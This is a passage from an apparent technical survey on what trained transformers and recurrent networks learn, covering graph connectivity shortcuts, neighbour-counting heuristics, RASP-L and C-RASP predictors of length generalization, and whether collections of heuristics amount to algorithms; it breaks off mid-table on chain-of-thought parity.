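Making recurrent networks easy to train in parallel limits what they can compute. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (2026) proves, assuming standard conjectures, that nonlinear recurrent networks can solve problems that linear ones cannot, and that solving them takes deeper circuits. In its experiments on a version of graph connectivity, only the nonlinear networks did well.

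## Graph connectivity: training data choose between the rule and the shortcut

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that join pairs of them. In the connectivity task, a network receives the edges and must decide for every pair of nodes whether a path connects them. The task is global because removing one edge from a long chain cuts off every node on one side from every node on the other.

An exact method uses the *adjacency matrix* $A$, a table with a row and a column for each node. An entry is 1 if an edge joins the two nodes and 0 if not. The diagonal entries are also 1, so each node counts as its own neighbour. In the matrix power $A^k$, the entry for two nodes is the number of ways to get from one to the other in $k$ moves, where staying put also counts as a move. For the chain 1–2–3–4, the first three powers are

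$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&1&1&0\\0&1&1&1\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix},\quad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}2&2&1&0\\2&3&2&1\\1&2&3&2\\0&1&2&2\end{pmatrix},\quad A^3=\begin{pmatrix}4&5&3&1\\5&7&6&3\\3&6&7&5\\1&3&5&4\end{pmatrix}$$

The top right entry, for nodes 1 and 4, is 0 until $A^3$, where it becomes 1 because exactly one three-move route leads from node 1 to node 4. Without the edge between 2 and 3, the entry would be 0 in every power.

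In a graph with $n$ nodes, a shortest path has at most $n-1$ edges, so the positive entries of $A^{n-1}$ mark exactly the connected pairs. Repeated cubing gives $A^3$, $A^9$ and $A^{27}$, so even long paths need few rounds. Merrill and Sabharwal's *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that transformers can solve connectivity if the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the number of nodes. Transformers with a fixed number of layers cannot solve the directed version at every size unless the complexity class NC1 equals the seemingly larger class NL, which most theorists doubt.

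### Counting neighbours instead of following edges

A rule that needs much less computation is to call two nodes connected if both have many neighbours. Ye and colleagues trained transformers on random graphs of 20 nodes with an 8% chance of an edge between any two nodes, so a node had about 1.5 neighbours on average. In very large random graphs with this average, about 60% of the nodes are in one large connected piece. A node with three neighbours is in that piece 94% of the time, and a node with one neighbour 60% of the time. Two nodes with three neighbours each are therefore connected about 87% of the time, compared with about 36% for two nodes with one neighbour each.

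The rule fails on two separate *cliques*, groups in which every node has an edge to every other. In two cliques of ten, every node has nine neighbours, so the rule wrongly connects the cliques. The number of neighbours also doesn't show which of two separate chains of ten a node is on, because nearly every node has two.

Ye and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on a billion random graphs, each used once. They counted a graph as solved only if the network got every pair of nodes right. The networks solved almost all new random graphs but close to 0% of graphs made of two chains or two cliques of ten nodes. Adding layers and trying many other training settings did not help.

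### Each layer triples the reach

Ye and colleagues analysed a simplified transformer to find out whether two layers are enough for such chains. Each node starts with a vector made up of its row of the identity matrix $I$ (which marks the node itself) and its row of $A$ (which marks its neighbours). A layer scores every pair of nodes by comparing their vectors, sets negative scores to zero, and uses the scores to combine the nodes' vectors. It appends the result to the existing vectors, whereas an ordinary transformer adds it to them.

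With the simplest possible weights, and leaving out a constant factor, the first layer computes

$$\big([I\;\;A]\,[I\;\;A]^\top\big)\,[I\;\;A] \;=\; [\,I+A^2\;\;\;\;A+A^3\,]$$

One layer can therefore reach $A^3$, which is enough for the chain of four nodes. In general, if each node already has information about all nodes within $m$ edges, two nodes up to $2m$ edges apart have overlapping information and get a positive score. Each can then copy the other's information, which extends its reach by another $m$ edges, to $3m$. Every layer therefore triples the reach, and $L$ layers handle every graph whose *diameter*, the length of the longest shortest path between connected nodes, is at most $3^L$.

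Ye and colleagues also proved that no choice of non-negative weights does better. Every such network makes a mistake on some graph of diameter $3^L+1$. If no layer ever gives a positive score to two disconnected nodes, information can spread only through overlaps, at most tripling its range per layer. Two nodes $3^L+1$ edges apart then get a score of zero, although they are connected. If some layer does give such a false positive on some graph, only a limited number of nodes can have produced it, and with non-negative weights no later layer can cancel it. The network then makes the same false positive on a new graph that contains a copy of those nodes and their edges, with the remaining nodes arranged in a chain of $3^L+1$ edges.

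Trained networks had the same limit, even though their weights could become negative. Simplified networks with two layers were at least 99% accurate on pairs up to 9 edges apart, and those with three layers on pairs up to 27 edges apart. Both were unreliable beyond those distances. An ordinary two-layer transformer also had a limit of 9 edges. A chain of ten nodes has 9 edges, so two layers are enough for the chains on which the first networks failed.

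The general construction in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* uses 30 layers to guarantee correct answers on graphs of up to 32 nodes, whereas the simplified network uses three layers for any graph of up to 28 nodes. The difference probably arises partly because Ye and colleagues' network receives a node's whole row of the matrix as a single symbol and has vectors that get longer as the graph grows.

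### Two parts of the weights

The numbering of the nodes is arbitrary, so renumbering them should not change how a layer works. Ye and colleagues proved that a layer with non-negative weights has this property only if each block of its weights is a combination of the identity matrix $I$ and the all-ones matrix $J$.

The $I$ part follows edges and computes powers of $A$. It compares two nodes' vectors position by position, so it gives a positive score only when the vectors overlap. The $J$ part adds up each node's entries and multiplies the two totals. In the first layer it computes $AJA = dd^\top$, where $d$ lists how many neighbours each node has, counting itself, so the score for two nodes is the product of their neighbour counts.

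For nodes 1 and 4 of the four-node chain, this product is 2 × 2 = 4. Removing the middle edge disconnects the two nodes and lowers their entry in $A^3$ from 1 to 0, but the product stays at 4.

Networks with one, two and three layers, trained without constraints from random starting weights, all ended up close to this combination of $I$ and $J$. The decomposition therefore describes what these networks learned, and researchers can use it to measure directly how much of a network's weights belongs to the heuristic.

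### Why long paths strengthen the heuristic

The training procedure turns the score of each pair into a probability $p$ that the two nodes are connected, and penalises wrong probabilities. Consider a small increase in the $J$ part, which raises the score of nodes $i$ and $j$ by an amount proportional to $D_{ij}$. None of these amounts is negative. The penalty changes in proportion to

$$\sum_{\text{unconnected pairs}} D_{ij}\;-\;\sum_{\text{connected pairs}}\frac{1-p_{ij}}{p_{ij}}\,D_{ij}$$

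Training increases the $J$ part when this difference is negative and shrinks the $J$ part when the difference is positive. Every unconnected pair counts against the $J$ part with weight 1. Every connected pair counts in its favour, with a weight that falls as the network gives the connection a higher probability. The weight is 9 at a probability of 10% and 1/9 at 90%.

If two connected nodes are more than $3^L$ edges apart, the $I$ part contributes nothing to their score, however long training lasts. Their predicted probability stays near zero and their weight stays large unless the $J$ part raises the score. A connected graph also has no unconnected pairs to counteract an increase in the $J$ part. Training on connected graphs with paths this long therefore strengthens neighbour counting, even though the labels are correct.

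On graphs within reach, the $I$ part can raise the probability of every connected pair towards 1, so the $J$ part is no longer needed. The unconnected pairs in disconnected graphs then push the $J$ part towards zero. In a one-layer network trained on graphs of eight nodes, both parts grew during roughly the first 200 of 10,000 steps, while even easy pairs still had low probabilities. After that, the $I$ part kept growing and the $J$ part shrank.

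The theorem is weaker than this account suggests. Under the theorem, the $J$ part vanishes if, at the weights where training ends, the first sum outweighs the second on average over the training graphs. This condition depends on the trained network, so one cannot check it from the training data alone. The evidence that choosing the right data is enough comes from the experiments.

### Choosing graphs within reach

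Ye and colleagues' remedy is to remove every training graph with a diameter above $3^L$. In the one-layer network, this raised the $I$ part's share of the squared weights to nearly 100% and kept the $J$ part from growing. The ordinary two-layer transformer also improved, with the same architecture and type of random graph as before. After training only on random 20-node graphs of diameter 9 or less, the transformer generalised to two separate chains of up to ten nodes and did better on two cliques.

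Removing too many graphs from the training data also does harm. A one-layer network has a reach of 3. When trained only on graphs of diameter 2 or less, it solved the shorter test chains but not the longer ones. With graphs of diameter up to 4, it had trouble with both lengths. A maximum diameter of 3 worked best, so the training data need to include graphs at the limit of the network's reach.

The filter does not have to be perfect. When the researchers mixed in varying shares of graphs beyond the network's reach, the one-layer network still solved the test chains perfectly as long as the $I$ part made up more than about 90% of its squared weights. They conclude that a small share of distant pairs is harmless, but give no general formula for how small it must be.

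The theory assumes the simplified architecture, with non-negative weights that treat all nodes alike. The experiments used random graphs of 8 to 64 nodes, but those that tested filtering used only 8 and 20 nodes, so they do not show that the remedy works on large graphs. Applying the remedy also requires an exact method for the task, to measure the diameter of each training graph.

Even a network that follows edges perfectly fails on paths longer than a known distance. By a strict standard, it has learned a truncated version of the algorithm, which is exact up to that distance.

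### Running the same layer more often

One way to extend the reach after training is to repeat a single layer more times. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, trained a layer with three repetitions on graphs made of eight separate four-node chains. When tested on two separate chains of 16 nodes, it got every pair of nodes right with six repetitions. With too few it missed connections, and with too many it wrongly treated the two chains as connected.

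Their analysis explains the false connections. Let $P$ be a version of the adjacency matrix with rows that add up to 1, and let $E$ be the matrix in which every entry is $1/n$. After $t$ repetitions the layer's output is

$$E+\gamma^{(3^t-1)/2}\,\big(P^{3^t}-E\big)$$

where $\gamma$ is a single number that training determines. If $\gamma$ is exactly 1, the output is a pure matrix power and its reach triples with each repetition. If $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, the output moves towards $E$, which gives all pairs the same score, connected or not.

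Training makes $\gamma$ smaller than 1 whenever there are too few training repetitions for information to spread fully through the connected pieces. This resembles Ye and colleagues' result, where a training depth too small to finish the computation also pushes the network towards a score that ignores the edges. The effect can be too small to notice after three repetitions but still ruin the answer after many more.

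Training with more repetitions brings $\gamma$ closer to 1 and widens the range of repetition counts that work, but it can also make training much slower. In one comparison with equal computing budgets, networks with up to four repetitions reached the best possible $\gamma$, while those with six or eight barely improved on their starting weights. Yang and colleagues assume a linear form of attention and idealised training on the full distribution of graphs, so the exact formula may not hold for ordinary transformers.

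### When random graphs are too easy

Random graphs can also contain too few long paths. Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained transformers on graphs with one-way edges and no cycles. The model received a start node and a goal, and had to output the next node on a path between them. They measured difficulty by *lookahead*, the number of steps one must search ahead to identify the correct next node. On a single chain, the lookahead is 1 however far away the goal is, because there is only one way to go.

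In ordinary random graphs, the lookahead is usually 1 or 2, and larger values are exponentially rarer. A six-layer transformer trained on 883 million such examples, with up to 41 nodes, had low accuracy even at lookaheads that occurred in its training data, such as 5. The same architecture was nearly perfect when its training examples were spread evenly across all lookaheads up to 20.

This result is compatible with that of Ye and colleagues, even though they improved their networks by removing graphs with long paths. Six layers were evidently enough for a lookahead of 20, so the network could solve the added examples. In both studies, the best training data contained many hard examples that the network could solve by following edges. A network that Saparov and colleagues trained on lookaheads up to 12 also solved lookaheads of 13 and 14 but nothing larger, much as Ye and colleagues' networks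 did worse when their training data lacked graphs at the limit of what they could solve.

The successful networks used a method similar to matrix powers. For each node they stored a set of nodes reachable from it, and each layer merged overlapping sets, which can double their range. Saparov and colleagues traced this process by changing individual attention weights and inputs, and it explained almost all the examples they examined. But the networks often merged smaller sets than they could have. They had more layers than the training examples needed, so training did not require them to extend their range as far as possible. This may explain why they failed beyond a lookahead of 14.

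Saparov and colleagues trained an eight-layer network on good data 14 times for each graph size, keeping the number of examples fixed. The share of successful runs fell towards zero as the graphs grew. On graphs of 31 nodes, larger networks did not reliably need less training to find the solution. The researchers tested small networks and did not rule out that much larger ones, or a gradual increase in difficulty, would help.

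Letting the network write out its search lowered the number of layers it needed, but larger graphs remained harder to learn. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) show that this difficulty can be avoided by proving that a two-layer transformer can learn *depth-first search*, which follows one branch until it ends and then backs up to try another. They trained it only on renumbered copies of one small graph with its search steps. In a test with 16 nodes, the trained network eventually chose a correct next step in all 64,325 situations from 300 random graphs. However, the first layer was fixed in advance, and the second started from specially chosen weights.

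The shortage of hard cases in random graphs also affects tests of large language models. Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, calculated that the graphs in the hard part of a popular benchmark have an average lookahead of at most about 1.8. OpenAI's o3-mini found correct paths in 99% of them, and DeepSeek's R1 in 96%. On new graphs with lookaheads of up to 800, these models' accuracy dropped abruptly once the lookahead was large enough.

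### One graph stored in the weights

In all these studies, the network reads a new graph each time. Roy and Saparov (2025), in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, used a single graph throughout training and gave the network only pairs of nodes, never the graph itself. They trained the network on labelled pairs to predict whether a path of one-way edges led from the first node to the second, then tested it on pairs left out of training.

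The networks did this almost perfectly on a two-dimensional grid of 100 nodes whose edges all pointed right or up. On such a grid, a path leads from one node to another exactly when neither coordinate decreases. A network can therefore assign coordinates to each node and compare them, without following any edges. This rule is exact for that graph but doesn't help with a different one.

Accuracy was only about 80% on ten separate chains of ten nodes each, and about 60% on ten chains of five nodes. Always answering "no" would have scored at least 75%, because at least that share of the test pairs on chains were unconnected. Larger networks improved the results on grids but not on these chains.

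Two coordinates are always enough to represent separate chains, although Roy and Saparov suggest that such chains do not fit easily into a space with few dimensions. For the chains A→B→C and D→E→F, one can place A, B and C at (1, 11), (2, 12) and (3, 13), and D, E and F at (11, 1), (12, 2) and (13, 3). Moving along a chain increases both coordinates, while moving from one chain to the other always decreases one of them. The grid rule therefore works here too, so the difficulty must lie in finding suitable coordinates from the examples.

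The results for longer chains support this. Accuracy approached 100% with ten chains and 200 nodes or more. A node in a chain of 20 is connected to 19 others, while a node in a chain of five is connected to only four, which leaves few examples from which to infer its chain and its position in that chain.

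## What the cases have in common and where they differ

None of the six tasks has an exact rule that skips part of the input, but they differ in how accurate a heuristic that takes little compute can be.

| Task | Best cheap heuristic | Does the exact rule fit in a single pass? | What trained transformers learned | Inputs that expose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 54% at 101 bits, from which symbol is more common | Yes, but tiny errors in the weights ruin it on long strings | A table from the number of ones to the answer | Numbers of ones absent from training |
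| Brackets, one type | 94% at length 40, from equal counts | Yes | Anything from counting to nearly exact nesting | Equal counts with wrong nesting |
| Primality | 80% from the last digit, 94% from all primes below 100 | Unknown; impossible at fixed precision | Mostly the last digit or a few small divisors | Composites ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9 |
| Multiplication | Outer digits mostly right, whole answers almost never | Not ruled out; two layers are enough for four digits | Outer digits first, middle digits only with help | Middle digits, longer numbers |
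| Swaps, five objects | 1 in 60, from parity | Not at every length, unless TC0 equals NC1 | Merging in pairs, or parity first | Longer sequences |
| Connectivity | About 78% of pairs, from neighbour counts | Up to a distance that triples with each layer | Following edges, mixed with counting neighbours | Two separate chains or cliques |

The scores have different baselines. Guessing is right 50% of the time on balanced tests of parity, brackets and primality, but only one time in 120 for the order of five objects. For connectivity, always answering "not connected" would be right for 64% of pairs in very large random graphs as sparse as those of Ye and colleagues.

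Networks fell short both on tasks where heuristics are nearly useless and on tasks where they are nearly sufficient, but they failed in different ways. On primality and brackets, a network could settle on a rule that covers most of the training examples and still score highly. Parity and swaps have no such rule, and networks either stayed at chance or learned something that uses every symbol but breaks down outside the training range. Multiplication involves both situations in a single answer, because good heuristics exist for the outer digits but not for the middle ones.

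### Locality and memory as predictors

*Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (2025) provides a broad test of whether networks learn local tasks and fail on global ones. Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues trained transformers, simple recurrent networks and LSTMs on 18 yes-or-no tasks, using 10,000 strings of up to 40 symbols for each task, and tested them on strings of up to 500 symbols. They drew half of the invalid strings at random and made the other half by editing valid strings, usually in only a few places. The table shows average accuracy over ten runs for seven of the tasks.

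| Question about the string | Class | Transformer | Simple recurrent | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the first symbol a 1? | regular | 98% | 80% | 94% |
| Is the number of changes between 0 and 1 even? | regular | 99% | 60% | 83% |
| Does it consist of 01 repeated? | regular | 72% | 97% | 97% |
| Is the number of ones odd? | regular | 56% | 71% | 90% |
| Are the brackets valid (two types, depth up to 3)? | regular | 70% | 95% | 91% |
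| Are there more ones than zeros? | context-free | 97% | 90% | 95% |
| Is this binary multiplication correct? | context-sensitive | 70% | 74% | 78% |

The transformers scored 97% on majority, which depends on every bit, but only 72% on checking that a string consists of 01 repeated, which just requires comparing neighbouring symbols and looking at the two ends. The second task may be difficult because a single fault anywhere makes the string invalid but changes an average over 500 positions by only 1/500. Butoi and colleagues also found that the transformer had the most trouble with invalid strings one or two edits away from a valid one, which fits this explanation. Similarly, the networks in Singhal and colleagues' experiments could detect an eight-bit pattern in 20 bits but hardly in 100, although the shortage of training examples also contributed.

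A task can also depend on fewer symbols than its wording suggests. The number of changes between 0 and 1 in a string is even exactly when the first and last symbols are the same, so checking whether it is even takes only those two symbols, although the task sounds like parity. The transformers scored 99% on it.

The "class" column refers to the *Chomsky hierarchy*, which sorts languages by the memory needed to recognise them. Regular languages need a fixed amount of memory, context-free languages need a stack, and context-sensitive languages may need a workspace as long as the input. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), Grégoire Delétang and colleagues used this hierarchy to study which networks generalise to longer inputs. Butoi and colleagues object that the hierarchy concerns accepting or rejecting strings, whereas Delétang's networks had to output strings. The change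 of format affected results on the task about changes between 0 and 1. Delétang's transformers struggled with it while the recurrent networks excelled, and Butoi and colleagues found the opposite. Transformers failed at parity in both studies.

The Chomsky hierarchy predicts reasonably well which tasks recurrent networks can learn. When Butoi and colleagues used longer strings to select the models, their best simple recurrent networks were perfect on six of the seven regular tasks and on none of the other eleven. For transformers, the hierarchy gets the order of difficulty wrong, since they learn majority much more easily than parity even though majority is in a higher class.

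### Short programs for a transformer

Zhou and colleagues proposed measuring a task's difficulty by the operations a transformer can perform. They used RASP, a programming language in which each line compiles into at most one transformer layer. A line can transform every symbol separately, or it can imitate attention by letting each position select earlier positions that meet some condition and combine their values. RASP has no loops. Their version, RASP-L, leaves out operations that seem hard to learn. It allows only small whole numbers and no arithmetic with positions beyond comparing two of them or moving to the next one.

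Sorting takes one line:

```
kqv(x, x, x, gt, reduction='min')
```

Each position selects all symbols so far that are greater (`gt`) than its own and outputs the smallest of them. Suppose the list is 4, 12, 3, 7 and the network has already written 3, 4. The current symbol is 4 and the greater ones are 12 and 7, so the next output is 7. The same rule works for a list of any length.

According to the *RASP-L conjecture*, a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and the training data rule out any shorter program that fails on longer inputs. The experiments fit the conjecture well. Transformers whose longest training lists had at least 35 numbers were good at sorting lists of 50. On parity and addition, for which Zhou and colleagues found no simple program, accuracy was at chance on inputs only five symbols longer than those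 in training.

In copying, a small change to the inputs can determine whether a network succeeds on longer strings. If no symbol occurs twice in the string, the network can find the symbol it has just written and output the one that follows it. Networks that learned to copy strings of up to 40 such symbols copied strings of 50 perfectly. When there are only two different symbols, the one just written can match several places in the string, so the network has to keep track of its position. Networks that learned to copy these strings failed on longer ones.

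Researchers can test the condition on training data more strictly by changing the data while keeping the task the same. Zhou and colleagues put a marker before each digit of an addition problem to show its column. Networks trained on random sums then handled longer random sums but failed on sums such as 381 + 619, where a carry runs through every column. Long carries are rare in random sums, so a rule that ignores them fits the training data. When the researchers made carry chains of all lengths equally common in the training data, the networks also generalised to these sums. The training data in Li and colleagues' bracket experiments also fit two rules, and some networks learned one and some the other.

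A weak point of the conjecture is that it relies on program length, which depends on the language. In ALTA, Shaw and colleagues' language, the bit-by-bit parity program is shorter than the counting program, yet networks learned something like the counting program. RASP-L has no loops, so the bit-by-bit program cannot be written in it. RASP-L therefore gives the better prediction here, but only because its designers built the limits of a transformer into it. Zhou and colleagues also found a case in which their measure works better than another measure of simplicity, the degree of the lowest-degree polynomial that fits the data. They do not claim that a trained network's weights resemble the program.

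### Programs that can only count

RASP-L lacks a complete formal definition, so nobody can prove that a task has no program in it. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with an extended version of C-RASP, the counting language described in the section on brackets. Each line of a C-RASP program produces a number or a yes-or-no answer at each position. A line can count the positions so far where some condition holds; add, subtract or compare counts; or combine yes-or-no answers. The extended version can also refer to nearby positions and use repeating position patterns, such as odd and even positions.

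Their example checks whether a string of a's and b's contains "ab". On the string "baab" it runs as follows.

| Line of the program | b | a | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Count the a's directly before this position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Is line 1 at least 1? | no | no | yes | yes |
| 3. Is this symbol b, and is line 2 "yes"? | no | no | no | yes |
| 4. Count the positions so far where line 3 is "yes" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
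| 5. Is line 4 at least 1? | no | no | no | yes |

A C-RASP program can compare two counts, which is all majority needs, but it has no general way to test whether a count is even. For this reason C-RASP cannot express parity, as Huang and colleagues proved. This also rules out tracking swaps, since with two objects that task is parity.

They connected C-RASP to learning through an idealised learner. For each length $n$, the learner chooses a transformer that is right on all inputs up to length $n/2$ and has a near-minimal penalty. The penalty grows with the number of layers and heads, the precision, the size of the weights, and the attention that position labels cause between distant positions. If a C-RASP program solves the task, then for all large enough $n$, the chosen transformer is right on all inputs up to length $n$.

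The proof works by elimination. The penalty stays bounded, so the learner can choose from only finitely many algorithms. Each wrong algorithm fails on some input, so once the training inputs are long enough to include a failure of each, only correct ones remain.

Another theorem limits what the guarantee can cover. Suppose Alice sees the first half of an input and Bob the second. For any task that meets the theorem's conditions, Alice can send Bob a message whose length grows only logarithmically with the input length, and Bob can then compute everything the transformer computes in the second half. But to check a copy of an arbitrary string, Bob would need the whole original, which is too long for such a message. The guarantee therefore excludes copying with repeated symbols and adding long numbers.

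Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on lengths from 101 to 150. They had found C-RASP programs for 13 of the 17 regular languages they tested and proved that none exists for the other four. The transformers generalised to the longer inputs only on the 13 languages with programs. All 17 languages are in TC0, so membership in that class could not have predicted the difference. But the researchers picked training settings that worked well up to length 100, so the results don't show how a typical run performs. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes C-RASP as the standard formalism for studying what transformers like those in current language models can do.

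### How much training data a program needs

The guarantee holds only from some unspecified length onwards, which led to an apparent contradiction. C-RASP cannot express parity in general, but it can when the number of a's is capped, because a program can list every allowed count (0, 2, 4 and so on up to $2k$). Networks should therefore generalise on capped parity for any $k$, but they fail even at moderate values of $k$.

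Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, explain this by the size of the program. A program that checks for "more than $k$ a's" only has to contain the number $k$, which takes about log $k$ symbols. They proved that in two restricted versions of C-RASP, the length of any program for capped parity is at least proportional to $k$. They also proved that the number of training examples required is at most exponential in the length of the program. This upper bound is polynomial in $k$ for counting but exponential in $k$ for capped parity, though capped parity might need fewer examples than the bound allows.

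The networks in these experiments had four layers, and the test strings were two to three times as long as the longest training strings. When the networks checked for more than $k$ a's, accuracy was at least 93.8% for all values of $k$ from 2 to 64. When they also had to check that a's outnumber b's, it was at least 96.8%. On capped parity, accuracy fell from 93.1% at $k = 4$ to 84.2% at $k = 8$ and 74.2% at $k = 64$.

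The networks scored lower on parity than a rule that ignores parity would. Half of the test strings are valid, a quarter have an odd number of a's, and a quarter have an even number above the cap. The rule "accept if there are at most $2k$ a's" classifies the valid strings and the last group correctly, which already gives 75%. It also correctly rejects odd strings above the cap, and most long odd strings are above it. By the sampling method the paper describes, this rule would score about 97% at $k = 8$ and 95% at $k = 64$. The networks clearly failed to generalise, but we can infer little from their overall accuracy about how much parity they computed.

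The length of the training strings can matter more than their number. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, prove that with $N$ random training strings of up to $K$ symbols, the error on longer strings is at most proportional to

$$\frac{1}{N\cdot a(K)}, \qquad a(K)=\Pr\big[\text{at least } C \text{ heads in } K \text{ tosses}\big]$$

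where each toss comes up heads with probability 1 divided by the number of different symbols. $C$ is a length with the property that two networks of the given sizes that agree on all inputs up to $C$ agree on every input. Take two symbols and $C = 15$. With $K = 15$, $a(K)$ is 1 in 32,768. With $K = 30$ it is 57%, so doubling the length improves the bound as much as 19,000 times as many examples would. The theorem covers idealised learning by transformers with fixed precision and no position labels, which cannot even compute majority at every length. Still, it gives a reason why training near the limit of what a network can do helped in the connectivity experiments.

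### The share of weights that solve a task

Another way to predict what training finds is to measure how common correct weights are. In *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, Zhu and Chiang (2026) calculate the probability that weights chosen uniformly at random between $-B$ and $B$ solve a task on every input of length $n$.

| Task | Share of weights that solve it | Accuracy at ten times the training length |
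|---|---|---|
| Report the first symbol | does not shrink with $n$ | 100% |
| Majority | proportional to $1/(n \log n)$ | 83% |
| Report the symbol at a requested position | proportional to $1/n^3$ | 60% |
| Parity | zero once $n$ exceeds the network's width by more than 1 | not trained |

For majority, the network must place one boundary between two neighbouring counts, and the gap between them narrows as the string grows. Looking up a requested position is harder, even though the answer depends on only one bit, because attention has to peak at the right place for every possible request. Errors in the weights are multiplied by the position number or its square, so an error that is harmless at position 5 can give the wrong answer at position 500. For parity, the answer flips each time the count increases by one, but a small network of fixed width can produce only a fixed number of flips.

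Zhu and Chiang then redesigned the lookup network so that the error multiplied by the squared position no longer grows with the input. The share of solutions rose to the order of $1/n$, and accuracy at ten times the training length rose from 60% to 85%. This result is better evidence for the measure than the ranking in the table because the task stayed the same. The ranking compares networks with different inputs, since the first-symbol and lookup networks receive position labels and the majority network does not.

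These results concern single-layer transformers of fixed width, with attention scores multiplied by log $n$ and no layer normalisation or residual connections. For parity, a share of zero means only that such a network cannot compute it, so it does not explain why deeper networks fail when suitable weights exist. Hahn and Rofin's results on fragile solutions are more relevant to deeper networks. The study also includes an exception. When Zhu and Chiang gave the majority network wave-shaped position labels, the share of solutions shrank much faster, as $1/(n^3 \log n)$, but accuracy was slightly higher, at 87.5%.

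### Where the predictors disagree

Average sensitivity and C-RASP give the same predictions for majority and parity, but different ones for the task of deciding whether the last symbol other than e is b in a string of a's, b's and e's. A random string has on average only about 1.5 positions where changing the symbol can change the answer, so the task has very low sensitivity. A recurrent network needs to remember only one symbol to solve it. But C-RASP cannot express the task, roughly because counts do not show which symbol came last. C-RASP is the better predictor here, since Huang and colleagues' transformers failed to generalise on the task.

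C-RASP predicts performance less well on strings that consist of 01 repeated. It has a program for them, yet Butoi and colleagues' transformers averaged 72% and the best one reached only 86%. Butoi and colleagues used wave-shaped position labels, while Huang and colleagues used learned labels with random shifts, or none. Huang and colleagues also trained their networks to predict the allowed next symbols at every position. Any of these differences might explain the result, so having a C-RASP program for a task doesn't guarantee that a transformer will learn it in an ordinary training run.

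None of these measures accounts for the starting weights, which determined the outcome when Gatmiry and colleagues trained networks to sort. The single-stage networks' failure on longer lists is surprising because sorting has a one-line RASP-L program and a single layer can do it. The success of the two-stage networks, which use both attention layers, is also surprising. All the training lists had the same length, and Zhou and colleagues had found that counting does not generalise at all under that condition. A single training length may have been enough here because there were no position labels.

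Their analysis suggests why the extra stage helps with sorting. In the two-stage networks, the first layer mostly handles numbers whose successor is close, and the second handles larger gaps. At intermediate gaps, the first layer appears to supply an upper limit for the next number, so the second only has to search a narrow range. The second layer attended to the correct next number 99.5% of the time, compared with 86% for the first. In single-stage networks, attention spread over about 3.6 candidates at the training length, compared with 1.5 in two-stage networks. Longer lists pack the candidates closer together.

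Deeper solutions generalised worse when the task was finding the smallest number in a list. On a third task, making up an amount by always taking the largest coin that fits, greater reliance on the second layer went with better generalisation, but much less reliably. Gatmiry and colleagues could steer networks towards either sorting method by changing the scale of the starting weights in each layer, so the method a network learns cannot be predicted from the task alone.

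### Is a large collection of heuristics an algorithm?

Some researchers doubt that the distinction between heuristics and algorithms applies inside a network. Their main example is Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer trained on random games of Othello to predict legal moves. It receives only a list of moves, but its internal values encode the state of the board. In 2024, researchers found signs that it works out the board from many separate rules, each limited to a small area. For example, one neuron fires when a player has just moved to A4 and there are pieces on B4 and C4. It then marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This rule does not work elsewhere on the board, and the neuron sometimes fires wrongly, but later layers then correct the result.

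*The Heuristics Hypothesis* draws a general claim from this kind of finding. It defines a heuristic as a simple, local and interpretable function learned from the training data, and proposes that networks generalise by combining heuristics in new ways. On this view, a large enough collection of heuristics can do anything an algorithm can.

The disagreement is partly about words, because that definition describes the parts of a network, whereas a heuristic here means a complete rule that fails on some class of inputs. An exact procedure can have very simple parts. For example, the bit-by-bit parity program applies the same rule at every position, using only two bits of information each time. Finding simple local functions inside a network therefore does not show whether the whole network is exact.

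It is also unclear whether a transformer could play Othello in a more orderly way. Which pieces a move flips depends on who owned them before, and that depends on earlier flips. A person updates the board after every move, but a transformer with eight layers cannot feed its finished board back into its earlier layers. A collection of partial rules may be close to the best that this architecture allows. Some other networks do more than match patterns on the current board. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that the chess program Leela represents future moves internally and that its choice in some positions depends on them.

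The linguist Tom McCoy distinguishes heuristics from general procedures by behaviour. A collection of heuristics with no compact description should work best on common kinds of input, while a general procedure should work best on inputs that need few steps. These predictions differ for ciphers that shift every letter by the same number of places, because a shift of 13 is by far the most common online but a shift of 1 is the simplest. GPT-4 was unusually good at shifts of 13, as a collection of heuristics would be, but it also did better with small shifts than with large ones, as a general procedure would. A defender of the heuristics view can reply that repeatedly applying a rule for moving one letter forward would also produce better results on small shifts.

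A sharper test is whether a network can handle inputs of any size by reusing its rules or needs new ones. A parity network that looks up the number of ones needs another table entry for each higher count. Charton's networks needed another divisor for each new group of answers. Zetzsche and colleagues' lower bound shows the same growth more generally, since the size of every program for capped parity in their restricted languages increases in proportion to the cap. However large such a collection is, some longer input falls outside it. The parity network of Chi and colleagues, by contrast, reused the same four cases at every length tested. By this test, a collection of heuristics becomes an algorithm when repeatedly applying a fixed set of them covers inputs of every size.

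Taken literally, this is a test no physical network can pass, because every network has finite precision and a finite number of layers. We can still compare how fast the number of rules has to grow with input size. This comparison isn't possible for Othello, because the board always has 64 squares and a game lasts at most 60 moves. A complete collection of local rules would be exact for Othello, and we couldn't tell it apart from a more compact method by looking at the network's behaviour. Othello-GPT's collection is not quite complete, since the model's top prediction is an illegal move about once in 10,000 predictions.

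## Writing out the steps or writing a program

With a chain of thought, a network does not have to find the parity of a long string all at once. It can write the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on to the end. For 10110, with 1 for odd and 0 for even, it writes:

| Bit read | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
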